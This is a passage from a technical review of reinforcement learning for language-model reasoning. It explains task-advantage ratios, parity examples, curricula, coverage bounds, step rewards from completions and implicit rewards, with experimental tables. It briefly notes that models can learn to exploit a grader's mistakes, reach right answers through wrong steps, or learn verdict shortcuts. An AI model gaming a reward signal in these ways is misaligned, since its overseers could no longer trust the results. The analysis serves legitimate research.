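The model in this theory starts with a fixed set of skills. Each skill reads the text so far and writes one token, such as the next digit of a sum. At every step the model picks a skill at random, with probabilities that depend only on the step number. Training changes these probabilities but not the skills. Barzilai and colleagues chose this design because experiments suggest that language models acquire most of their skills in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mainly selects among them.

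Training discards every failed attempt and makes the choices in the successful ones more likely. What happens to a skill at a given step depends on its task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success if the model picks the skill at this step) / P(success if it picks another skill).

Suppose the model picks a certain skill in half of its attempts, and succeeds 60 percent of the time with it and 40 percent of the time without it. The ratio is 1.5. The skill then appears in 60 percent of the successful attempts but only 50 percent of all attempts, so training on the successes makes it more common. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the expected change in the skill's score, the number from which the model computes its probability, is proportional to

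P(skill | success) − P(skill) = P(skill | success) · (1 − P(skill)) · (1 − 1/ρ).

In the example, both sides equal 0.1. Only the last factor can be negative, so the ratio alone determines the direction of the update. Training favours a skill if its ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1, whether or not the skill is correct for that step.

For training to find the correct chain, the correct skill at every step must have a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some positive α, and every wrong skill a ratio below 1. This must hold for the base model, the pretrained model from which training starts, and for every policy that picks each correct skill at least as often as the base model does. Under these conditions, Barzilai and colleagues prove that the model reaches a success rate of 1 − ε after a number of updates on the order of

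(1 + 1/α) · *H*² · ln(*H*/*m*) / *m*²,

where *H* is the number of steps and *m* is the smaller of ε and the base model's lowest probability of picking a correct skill. Doubling the length of the chain therefore takes slightly more than four times as many updates. A skill that the base model rarely uses slows training down a great deal, because *m* enters as a square.

The bound is on the number of updates, and each update uses a batch of successful attempts. The batch size in the proof also grows as *H*², so the total number of successful attempts grows roughly as *H*⁴. Neither number includes the failed attempts that the learner generates and discards.

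### Cheap successes and informative ones

Parity meets the conditions of the theorem, but with a tiny α. Suppose the model reads an 8-bit string from left to right and keeps a running result. At each bit it chooses between two skills, combining the bit with the running result or skipping the bit and copying the result. If the hidden positions are 1, 4, 5 and 7, the model should combine at those positions and skip at the others.

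An attempt with even one wrong choice computes a different parity, so it gives the right answer for half of all strings. If the base model makes each of the eight choices by coin flip, the seven choices other than the one at a given bit are all correct in 1 of 128 attempts. The success rate is therefore 50.4 percent when the choice at that bit is correct and 50 percent when it is wrong. For *d* bits, α is 1/2^(*d* − 1), which is 1/128 for 8 bits and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 32.

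Reinforcement learning lets the model write down intermediate results, but this doesn't remove the gradient problem that parity poses for answer-only labels, because the reward for a correct final answer hardly depends on any one of those results. Detecting such a small effect takes on the order of 4ᵈ attempts for d bits, or about 10¹⁹ for 32 bits.

If a better base model makes each of the other 31 choices correctly with probability 0.9, it gets all 31 right in 3.8 percent of attempts. Making the remaining choice correctly then raises the success rate from 50 to 51.9 percent, a difference that a few thousand attempts are enough to detect. So RLVR can finish learning a 32-bit parity when the base model already makes most of the choices correctly, although it has no realistic chance of finding one from scratch.

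Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning problems are less sensitive to mistakes, since a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer without eliminating it. In their model, each wrong step *s* multiplies the chance of success by a factor λₛ below 1. The task-advantage ratio of the correct skill is then 1/λₛ, however long the chain is. If every mistake halves the chance of success, the ratio is 2 and α is 1.

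The number of updates then grows quadratically with the length of the chain, but the number of attempts may not. If the base model picks the correct skill half the time, each step multiplies the success rate by 0.75 on average. The table compares this problem with parity, both at the start of training.

| Steps | Parity: success rate | Parity: α | Halving: success rate | Halving: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
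| 8 | 50% | 0.008 | 10% | 1 |
| 32 | 50% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 50% | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1 in 3 trillion | 1 |

In the parity problem, successes are common but contain almost no information about the steps. In the other problem, each success is informative, but the learner may never see one on long chains. The theorem doesn't account for this difficulty because it counts only successful attempts. The success rate again depends on the base model. If it picks the correct skill 95 percent of the time, about 1 in 13 attempts succeeds even with 100 steps.

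### When training settles on the wrong steps

A correct step can also have a ratio below 1. Barzilai and colleagues show this with a problem small enough to check every case. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two tokens. It has two skills, "write 1" and "write 2". The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, but accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt is 1. Always writing 1 therefore passes every time, while always writing 2 passes half the time.

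Suppose the model writes 1 with probability *p* at each step. If it writes 1 at one step, it passes only if it also writes 1 at the other, which has probability *p*. If it writes 2, it passes only if the other token is also 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − *p*)/2. The task-advantage ratio for writing 1 is therefore

2*p* / (1 − *p*),

which is above 1 exactly when *p* is above one third. With *p* = 0.4, the ratio is 4/3, and training makes 1 more common until the model always passes. With *p* = 0.25, the ratio is 2/3, and training makes 1 less common until the model always writes 2.

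The reward curve does not show the failure. When a model starts at *p* = 0.25, its pass rate rises from 34 to 50 percent while the correct solution disappears from its attempts. The model can represent the perfect solution, and the proof assumes unlimited data in every batch, so neither a lack of capacity nor a lack of data causes the failure.

The trap depends on how the learner treats its failures, because this changes the mix of problems in each batch, which can matter as much as the choice of reward. The proof draws each batch from all successful attempts, so prompts on which the model often fails contribute fewer of them. But the paper describes a learner that retries each prompt until it succeeds. Every prompt 2 would then contribute 1, 1, the only chain that passes. With *p* = 0.25, 55 percent of the tokens in the batch would be 1s, and the same calculation shows that *p* would rise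 from any value between 0 and 1. The model would escape the trap, but it would need about 16 attempts for each prompt 2.

### Short problems among the long ones

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, asked what mix of problems a transformer needs to discover a step-by-step method by itself. In their task, the input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. For example, the chains may be

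3 → 8 → 1 → 6 → 2 and 7 → 4 → 10 → 5 → 9.

If the starting point is 8, the answer is 2. The model writes one point after another and stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if this is the right end and 0 otherwise, whatever the model wrote on the way.

A transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the task for all lengths in one step, assuming a standard conjecture about the power of shallow circuits. With intermediate points, it needs only one layer. But the model earns full reward whether it follows the links forward or mostly steps backwards, wandering up and down the correct chain for a very long time before it happens to reach the end.

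Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training finds the direct method if enough of the problems are short. Let *n* be the number of points in each chain, and let a share *c* of the training problems start within some fixed small number of links from the end. After a training time on the order of

*n*² / (*c* ε²),

the model steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every point, including on problems longer than any in training. Halving the share of short problems doubles the time. To keep the chance of any wrong step on a whole chain below 10 percent, ε must be about 0.1/*n*, so the bound for complete solutions grows with *n*⁴.

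If there are no short problems, and every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, training barely changes the model's behaviour for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

The reason is that an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump that changes the distance to the end by two or more links, the symmetry of the task makes the model equally likely to finish at either end, so its final answer is right half the time. Suppose the chance of such a jump is 10 percent at each step. From two links away, the model reaches the end without a jump 81 percent of the time if it always steps forward, so a preference for forward steps clearly raises the reward. From 100 links away, it avoids a jump for 100 steps only 0.003 percent of the time. It is therefore right about half the time whatever rule it follows, and a slightly better rule barely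 changes the reward.

In the terms of Barzilai and colleagues, a forward step has a clear task advantage near the end of a chain and almost none far from the end. The model applies the same weights at every point, so what it learns near the end works everywhere. In Barzilai and colleagues' own model, learning would not carry over from one step to another because the model makes a separate choice at each position.

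The theorem relies on several simplifications. The transformer has a single attention layer without the usual softmax, and training changes only the attention weights. The model may write only points, never the same one twice in a row, and it must start with a slight preference for forward over backward steps. The proof also excludes problems of intermediate length. This is probably a limitation of the proof, since training succeeded in experiments that included them. The main results also held in other experiments that dropped the fixed weights, the symmetric initialization and the ban on repeats.

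Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the prediction on language models. The models had to find the value of one variable in a set of arithmetic equations whose variables depend on one another. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the output followed the required format. The two base models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is a general model with three billion parameters, and a model that the researchers had pretrained on worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind.

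| Base model | Difficulty in training | Difficulty in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 15 | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 15 | 91.6% |
| Pretrained on easier problems | 20 only | 20 | 43.2% |
| Pretrained on easier problems | 1 to 20 | 20 | 84.8% |
| Pretrained on easier problems | 1 to 17 | 20 | 78.7% |

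Training on exactly the problems in the test gave the worst result for both models. Even a mixture of problems that stopped at difficulty 10 prepared them far better for difficulty 15. The hard-only runs had stopped improving, so ending too early doesn't explain their poor results. The variety in a mixture might itself help, so the researchers also compared mixtures with the same number of difficulty levels, the same share of the hardest problems and the same training budget. Including easy problems still improved accuracy substantially. Training on very easy problems alone did not work either.

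The language models also tended towards the efficient method. Another language model classified 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies. In 98 of them, the trained model traced the chain back from the target and then computed the values forwards. These experiments used small models and one kind of problem, so they support the proposed mechanism but don't show how often it matters in large-scale training.

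### Amplifying rare demonstrations

Base models have usually seen some worked solutions in pretraining, although short answers may be far more common. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this situation with the task of computing the parity of all the bits in a string. Each training text is a string followed by either all the running parities (a long text) or only the final parity. The share of long texts is *p*.

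A transformer quickly learns to write the running parities, since each depends only on the previous one and a single new bit. It can't learn to compute the parity of 50 bits in one step, so its short answers are right half the time. It writes long answers in a share *p* of its attempts, the same share as in the training data. With *p* = 0.25, random sampling therefore gives an accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5 percent.

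Language models often use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Here, this keeps the model from benefiting from the long texts. Of eight training texts with *p* = 0.25, two are long and begin with the first bit of the string, which is also the first running parity. The other six are short, and three of them happen to begin with the same value. Three of the five texts that begin this way stop after one token, so the most likely next token is the end marker. The model therefore stops there, and its answer is no better than a guess.

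Continuing becomes more likely than stopping once more than one third of the texts are long. At exactly one third, two of every six texts are long and two of the four short ones begin with the same value as the long ones, so stopping and continuing are equally likely. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this threshold for a simplified model and also observe it in transformers on strings of 25 bits. The one-third threshold of Barzilai and colleagues is unrelated and comes from a different calculation.

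Reinforcement learning raises the share of long answers because they are right more often than short ones. In eight attempts with *p* = 0.25, the two long ones are right and three of the six short ones are right by luck. Training on the five successes raises the share of long answers to 2/5, which is above the threshold of one third. Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so passing the threshold takes six rounds starting from 1 percent and 19 starting from one in a million. In the second case, though, the learner needs about a million attempts in the first round to find a single long answer.

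The theorem covers a chain of linear predictors trained with STaR, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p*, and the total number of updates is polynomial in the length of the string unless long texts are exponentially rare. The reward in the theorem checks every token of a long answer, so it is stricter than an outcome reward. The experiments used this reward and one that checks only the final token.

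With 50-bit strings and *p* = 0.25, greedy decoding stayed at chance accuracy through 50,000 pretraining updates on 256 texts each, or 12.8 million texts in total. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 percent within a small number of updates, while the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. Several algorithms gave this result. The main exception was STaR, which was unstable when sampling was very random and only the final token was rewarded. When reinforcement learning began too early in pretraining, the answers became longer but were not always correct, because the model had not yet learned to compute the running parities. On strings of 11 or 12 bits, pretraining alone eventually succeeded.

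The task-advantage ratio explains the contrast with the parity problem of Barzilai and colleagues. A long answer succeeds every time and a short one half the time, so the ratio for starting a long answer is about 2, however many bits the string has. The model only has to learn whether to write out the steps, because it already learned the steps themselves from the demonstrations in its pretraining data, which are effectively step labels. Tsilivis and colleagues report similar behaviour on multiplying numbers, and in Llama models trained on mixtures of short and long solutions to standard mathematics problems.

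### What the base model must cover

All these results depend on how often the base model produces something worth rewarding. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this by coverage. Earlier, coverage compared a new policy with a set of records. Here it compares the policy that training aims for with the base model:

*C* = the largest value of P(target policy writes *y*) / P(base model writes *y*), over all prompts and responses *y*.

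The learner has to draw roughly this many responses from the base model to get a good one by chance. For a single 20-step solution that the base model gets right with probability 1/2 at each step, *C* is again about a million.

Foster and colleagues separate two costs that are easy to confuse, the number of responses the learner has graded and the number it generates. A learner that explores cleverly can manage with few grades even if the coverage is poor. For a model with *d* adjustable weights on fixed features, an earlier method needs only about *d*²/ε² of them. But Foster and colleagues prove that any learner has to generate at least on the order of

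min(*C*, e^(*R*/β))

responses, where *R* is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the base model. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, the second term is about 22,000. A heavy penalty makes the problem easier only because the target policy then has to stay close to the base model. The bound holds even if the learner may also draw responses from any other model in its class.

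They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few grades and generates a number of responses polynomial in *C*. It does some of its computation when answering, by drawing many responses from the base model and choosing among them. Methods that only change the training objective and then sample from the resulting model cannot match both guarantees in polynomial time.

This result fits Jia and colleagues' theorem on total rewards, which bounds the amount of data a learner needs but not its computing time.

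A learner can sometimes avoid this problem if it is allowed to return to a partial response and try different continuations. Under further assumptions, including that the value of a partial response is a weighted sum of known features, Foster and colleagues replace coverage of the whole response with coverage of single tokens. In the 20-step example, this reduces the relevant number from about a million to 2.

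### Choosing problems by their failures

Coverage sets the price of one correct solution, and a learner can reduce the number of times it pays that price. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, begin with a simple method that many training systems use in some form. For each problem, the learner draws about *C* solutions from the base model, keeps those with the right final answer, and trains on them. Here *C* means that the base model writes the complete correct chain with probability at least 1/*C* on every problem. To reach an error of ε, the learner generates about

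*d* · *C* / ε

solutions, ignoring logarithms, where *d* measures the size of the model class, much as the VC dimension does for yes-or-no functions.

Most of this work goes into problems that the learner can already solve. The improved method is an automatic curriculum based on boosting, an old technique that combines many mediocre predictors into a good one. It works in rounds. The learner first trains a model that is right on about three quarters of the problems. It then lets its models answer new problems, uses the checker to see which ones they get wrong, and trains the next model on a selection weighted towards those. The final answer is a vote among all the models. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and each round needs expensive sampling for only about *d* problems. The total falls to about

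*d* · *C* + *d* / ε.

With *d* = 100, *C* = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 110,000 solutions instead of 10 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving grows as the target error shrinks, because the learner has to make up for poor coverage only once. The curriculum doesn't need problems ranked by difficulty in advance, because the model's mistakes show which ones are harder.

The same procedure reduces the need for step labels. If a teacher can write out solutions on request, the learner asks for them only on selected problems and needs about *d* of them instead of about *d*/ε (100 instead of 10,000 in the example). Rajaraman and colleagues point out that DAPO, an open-source training system, uses a similar idea when it drops problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail.

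These guarantees cover only the final answers. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck through wrong steps passes the filter, and the learner may train on it. The guarantees also don't count the computing time needed to fit a model to the surviving solutions. The theory assumes a perfect checker, a single correct answer to each problem and a base model that stays fixed, whereas practical systems usually sample from the latest version of the model. If the base model almost never solves a problem, the method drops that problem.

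### Building long solutions from short ones

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* studies machines that update a state by the same rule at each of *T* steps, such as one that computes a running parity. The base model can solve a block of *B* steps with reasonable probability but almost never solves all *T*. For example, if it gets each step right with probability 1/2, it solves a 100-step problem about once in 10³⁰ attempts and a 10-step block once in 1,024.

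The learner cuts each long problem into blocks, trains a model on the blocks, and then runs this model repeatedly, so that the final state of one block becomes the starting state of the next. Errors add up from block to block, and boosting then reduces them. The number of calls to the checker is at most about

*d*/ε + (*T*/*B*) · *d* · *C*₁ + *d* · *C*₂,

where 1/*C*₁ is the base model's probability of reaching the right state at the end of a block, and 1/*C*₂ its probability of getting every step in the block right. Coverage over the full length does not appear. After the initial cost, training proceeds as if the base model had been able to solve long problems from the start.

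However, the method needs more than an answer key that lists only the final results of long problems. The learner can check the state after any number of steps, because the end of a shorter problem is an intermediate state of a longer one. In effect, it has checks on the running result, like those that Emadi places every few steps. Cutting up a long problem also works only if the state contains everything that later steps need.

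*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) calculates how many checks a learner can avoid by using information from easier tasks when the checker accepts or rejects only complete answers. If all 20-bit answers are equally likely, the learner needs up to 1,048,575 checks to be certain of the right one. Each bit of information from a well-chosen easier task halves the number of candidates, so ten bits reduce the maximum to 1,023 checks.

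A curriculum usually puts the easier tasks first. Yueksel proves that this order loses nothing if the checker is exact, the available tasks are fixed, and the learner has firm limits on the number of tasks and checks. If only the average number of tasks matters, trying the target early can be much better, because a lucky success makes the remaining tasks unnecessary. When the checker makes mistakes, mixing tasks and checks can also reduce the final error.

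These limits describe an ideal learner that uses every bit it receives. Yueksel also trained a small transformer on tasks built from parities. Within a fixed training budget, the transformer used all the information from the easier tasks when the hidden rule had 5 dimensions and none when it had 11.

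## How step rewards are estimated from final answers

A checker that scores only final answers can also be used to grade a single step, if the learner can restart from that point. The learner stops an attempt after the step, completes it many times, and uses the share of correct answers as the grade. If six of eight completions are right, the grade is 0.75. Each grade requires several new completions, whereas the least-squares method for fixed records requires none.

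In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) graded the steps of about 440,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems in this way. A separate language model finished each partial solution eight times. The researchers considered a soft grade, which is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, and a hard grade, which is 1 if at least one completion does and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model on the hard grades so that it could grade new steps without completions.

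On 160 steps that people had also graded, hard grades from four completions were 86 percent accurate, but adding completions made them less accurate. Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer still reaches the right answer from it 5 percent of the time. Hard grading then marks the step as good with a probability of 19 percent after four completions, 34 percent after eight and 96 percent after 64. Soft grades moved closer to the human grades as the number of completions rose.

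Training with step rewards from this model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on competition problems. Training with a model that graded only whole solutions raised it to 31.3 percent. On grade-school problems, step rewards raised accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, while whole-solution grades raised it to 81.8 percent.

### Value, Q-function and advantage

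Let μ be the policy that completes the attempts. Reinforcement learning has names for the quantities that the completions estimate:

- value V(*s*): the chance of success from state *s* if μ takes all the remaining steps
- Q-function Q(*s*, *a*): the chance of success if the next step is *a* and μ takes the rest
- advantage A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*): the change in the chance of success caused by the step

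The soft grade estimates Q. To see how it differs from the advantage, suppose a problem takes three steps. In the first step, the solver chooses between an exact method and a rough estimate. The exact method works only if the second and third steps are both right, and each has one right and one wrong option. The rough estimate is right 60 percent of the time, whatever the solver writes afterwards. The completer makes every choice by coin flip.

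After the solver chooses the exact method, the completer succeeds a quarter of the time, so Q is 0.25. After it chooses the rough estimate, Q is 0.6. The value at the start is the average of the two, 0.425. Subtracting this from each Q gives an advantage of −0.175 for the exact method and 0.175 for the rough estimate.

| Step | Exact method, all steps right: Q | Exact method: advantage | Rough estimate: Q | Rough estimate: advantage |
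|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.175 | 0.6 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.75 | 0.575 | 1.8 | 0.175 |

A learner that maximises the sum of the Q-values chooses the rough estimate and succeeds 60 percent of the time, although the exact method would always succeed. Each Q-value includes whatever chance of success the solver already had, so the sum counts the early promise of the rough estimate three times. Advantages count only changes. On the exact route they add up to

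(0.25 − 0.425) + (0.5 − 0.25) + (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.425.

In the sum of advantages, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the solver's chance of success minus the completer's chance of success from the start. The completer's chance is the same for every solver, so the policy with the highest sum also succeeds most often. But the learner has to maximise the whole sum, because the right first step has a negative advantage here.

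### Two theorems about the practice

Jia and colleagues prove that this holds for any completer μ, even in random environments. The average sum of μ's advantages under a policy π is *J*(π) − *J*(μ), where *J* is the average total reward. Rewarding advantages therefore preserves the best policy, however bad the completer is.

Estimated advantages contain errors, so the theorem also bounds the damage. Let *e*² be the average squared error of the estimates over some distribution of states and actions, and let *C* be the coverage of that distribution, taking the worst case over all policies. If the learner's policy comes within ε of the best under the estimated rewards, its true reward falls short of the best possible by at most

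2*H* · √*C* · *e* + ε.

With 20 steps, a coverage of 2 and a typical error of 0.001, the first term is about 0.057. Estimating a 50 percent chance of success with an error that small takes about 250,000 completions of a single step, unless the learner can pool the results of similar steps.

The second theorem shows that maximizing Q-rewards can produce a suboptimal policy. Jia and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the best policy earns 1, but the best policy under Q-rewards earns only 2/3. The completer chooses badly in the state that leads to the full reward, so the route to that state has a low Q-value. On the other route, Q-rewards count the same success at both steps.

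The theorem shows that, in the worst case, even a perfectly estimated Q-function can train the wrong policy. It doesn't show that this usually happens, and *Math-Shepherd* achieved its gains with rewards much closer to Q than to the advantage.

### Whose progress to measure

If the advantages of every completer lead to the same best policy, the choice of completer might seem unimportant. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, show that it has a large effect on how quickly a model learns. They call the completer μ the prover and the model in training the base policy π. In their method, a step gets the credit

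Q^π(*s*, *a*) + α · A^μ(*s*, *a*).

The first term is the credit that ordinary policy-gradient training derives from the outcome reward. The second term rewards progress measured using the prover, and α sets its weight.

Using the model's own advantages (μ = π) does not change the direction of training. The value V is the same for every action available in a state, so subtracting it from Q leaves the average update unchanged. The second term therefore adds α times the update that the first term already gives.

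A very weak prover fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds even after a step that restates the question. Either way, most advantages are close to zero. This is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because a reward can be maximized by the right policy and still give a learner hardly any guidance towards it. If the prover fails until the last step is in place, the progress reward is the same as the outcome reward.

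One way to build a stronger prover is to let the base policy try *K* times and keep its best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *K* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ. Suppose *q* is 0.1 after one step and 0.3 after another. The prover's chances of success after these two steps differ by 0.2 for *K* = 1, 0.42 for *K* = 4 and 0.03 for *K* = 32. In search experiments, Setlur and colleagues found that *K* = 4 worked best for most models.

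The prover can be weaker than the model it helps. The analysis shows that each update improves the base policy more when the prover's advantages vary widely across the base policy's possible steps and when the two policies don't rank those steps very differently. A weak prover can meet both conditions. In reinforcement learning on Google's Gemma 2 models, the two-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both itself and the nine-billion-parameter model.

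Both models' final accuracy on competition mathematics was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and they matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations. Earlier automatic step rewards had added only one or two points. The iteration count excludes the completions needed to train the model that predicts the advantages.

### Step rewards inside an outcome model

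Generating completions takes a lot of computing, since a solution with ten steps and eight completions per step needs 80 extra attempts. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated that collecting step grades this way took 38.8 times as much computing as training a reward model on final answers. They proposed deriving step rewards from that outcome model instead.

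Their outcome model consists of two language models, one that training adjusts (π_θ) and a fixed reference (π_ref). Its reward for a complete solution *y* is

*r*(*y*) = β · ln(π_θ(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)).

Training on final-answer labels raises this number for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms for the tokens in one step gives that step's reward.

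Yuan and colleagues prove that the running sum up to a given step equals

β · ln(average of e^(*r*/β) over the reference model's completions).

This number lies between the average reward of the completions, which corresponds to the soft grade, and the largest reward, which corresponds to the hard grade. If half the completions earn 1 and half earn 0, the number is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.97 for β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments. The formula holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so only experiments can show whether the step rewards identify good steps.

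The implicit rewards worked better than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd for choosing the best of 64 solutions to competition problems, and further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve them. They are much worse at locating mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that the original method scores 24 or 25 out of 100 on this test, depending on how the step scores are computed.

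### A judge trained only on verdicts

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which trains a model to judge solutions in writing. The model reasons about a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. But training reinforces the whole response, so it favours reasoning that leads to correct verdicts, such as checking the steps.

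Fan and colleagues support this with a bound from information theory. Let *D* be the true verdict, *Y* the true step labels, *R* the model's internal representation before it starts reasoning, and *Z* the reasoning it writes. If the verdict is wrong with probability *P*, then

information in *Z* about *Y*, given *R* ≥ H(*D* | *R*) − H_b(*P*) − H(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

Here H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, and H_b(*P*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *P*. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the model cannot tell which before it reasons, so the first term is 1. Wrong verdicts in 10 percent of cases subtract 0.47, and if the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the answer, at least 0.43 bits remain.

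Reasoning can satisfy the bound without locating any mistake. Even the word "wrong" alone would satisfy it, because a wrong answer implies that some step is probably wrong, so the word carries information about the steps. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from its experiments. The table compares ProcessBench scores for the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after different kinds of training.

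| Training of the judge | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| Step labels from completions | 61.7 |
| Implicit rewards, 197,000 graded solutions | 41.5 |
| Verdict rewards, 3,200 graded solutions | 77.7 |

A version of the model that reasons longer improved from 60.3 to 85.2. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics problems left the first model's score at 62.8, so better problem-solving does not explain the gains. In a small human check of 60 solutions, the trained judge located the first error in 47 and also explained it correctly in 38 of those.

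Each term of the bound corresponds to a way the method can fail. If the model can predict the verdict without reasoning, the first term is small and nothing in training pushes it to check the steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may have learned this kind of shortcut, because its verdicts kept improving while its step labels got worse. If training fails to reduce wrong verdicts, the second term stays large. A version that wrote only labels, without reasoning, became worse at verdicts and gained only 0.7 points on steps.

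The third condition is a loose connection between steps and outcomes. An agent that searches the web or uses software may take only reasonable steps and still fail because it left something out. On such tasks, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. Fan and colleagues add a fourth condition, that the base model must already be able to express step-by-step checks.

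The method also differs from completions in judging whether a step is correct rather than estimating the chance of reaching the right answer from it. Fan and colleagues object that a model can still reach the right answer from a wrong step. Setlur and colleagues want to measure this chance of success, because a repetitive or even incorrect step may help a model find the answer. A teacher needs to know which steps are correct to explain an error, but a learner that only has to pass the checker may do better with rewards for progress. The experiments with the trained judge concern correctness and do not test whether its labels would train a better solver. When the judge picked the best of eight solutions, its average accuracy was 73.3 percent, hardly above the 72.8 percent of the same model without the training.

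### Comparisons at equal computing cost

Estimated step rewards should be judged against what outcome rewards could achieve with the same compute. The usual baseline is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several attempts at a problem, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares step rewards with GRPO over 1,668 training runs on six models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, step rewards from completions were ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates, but they finished 14.3 percentage points behind with the same number of generated tokens and 7.8 points behind with the same training time. None of four kinds of step reward beat GRPO in the same training time. Choosing problems that the model was predicted to solve about half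 the time helped by only 0.8 to 1.7 points, and doubling GRPO's initial learning rate came within half a point of that gain.

This is strong evidence against counting only updates, though it comes from small models and may not apply to every way of estimating steps. Restarting at one chosen step takes much less computation than grading every step. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a short run on programming problems, two such methods used 8 and 23 percent more tokens than GRPO. Reusing the text before the chosen step limited the increase, but training still took about 1.5 times as long. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar accuracy to outcome-only training with about half as many attempts, but does not fully count the computation used by the step grader.

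GRPO also gives some credit to individual steps without any extra completions. When several attempts in a group start with the same text, GRPO in effect averages the credit for that text over all of them, which amounts to a small Monte Carlo estimate. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) builds on this observation. A baseline trained with GRPO may therefore already have part of what explicit step grades add.

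### When every completion fails

Completions can distinguish good steps from bad ones only if some completions succeed. If none does, every step gets a grade of 0 and every estimated advantage is 0, however good the steps were. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, all eight completions of a step fail 99.2 percent of the time, and it takes about 3,000 completions to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. GRPO has the same problem. *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that when all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, the learner uses all the computation needed to generate them but gets no signal.

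A stronger completer can help, if one exists, but the learner must also be able to restart from the same state, which is easy with text. A robot, however, cannot return at will to the moment before it dropped a cup, which is why *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rejects such estimates for robotics.

Frequent successes don't guarantee informative grades either. In the parity problem, a completer that flips coins for the remaining choices gets the right answer about half the time, even when every step so far is correct. Unless few choices remain, the grades therefore hardly distinguish a correct start from a wrong one.

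## What experiments on language models have found

Since 2022, experiments have compared step-level and final-answer supervision on language models. Some researchers train a grader and use it to pick the best of many finished solutions, while others use its grades to train the model that writes the solutions. A grader that picks solutions well can still fail when used for training, because the model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

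### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One version learned from final answers. It started with five worked examples in its prompt and trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another version trained on human-written solutions, which are step labels. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. For each version, people checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct answers.

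| Trained on | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

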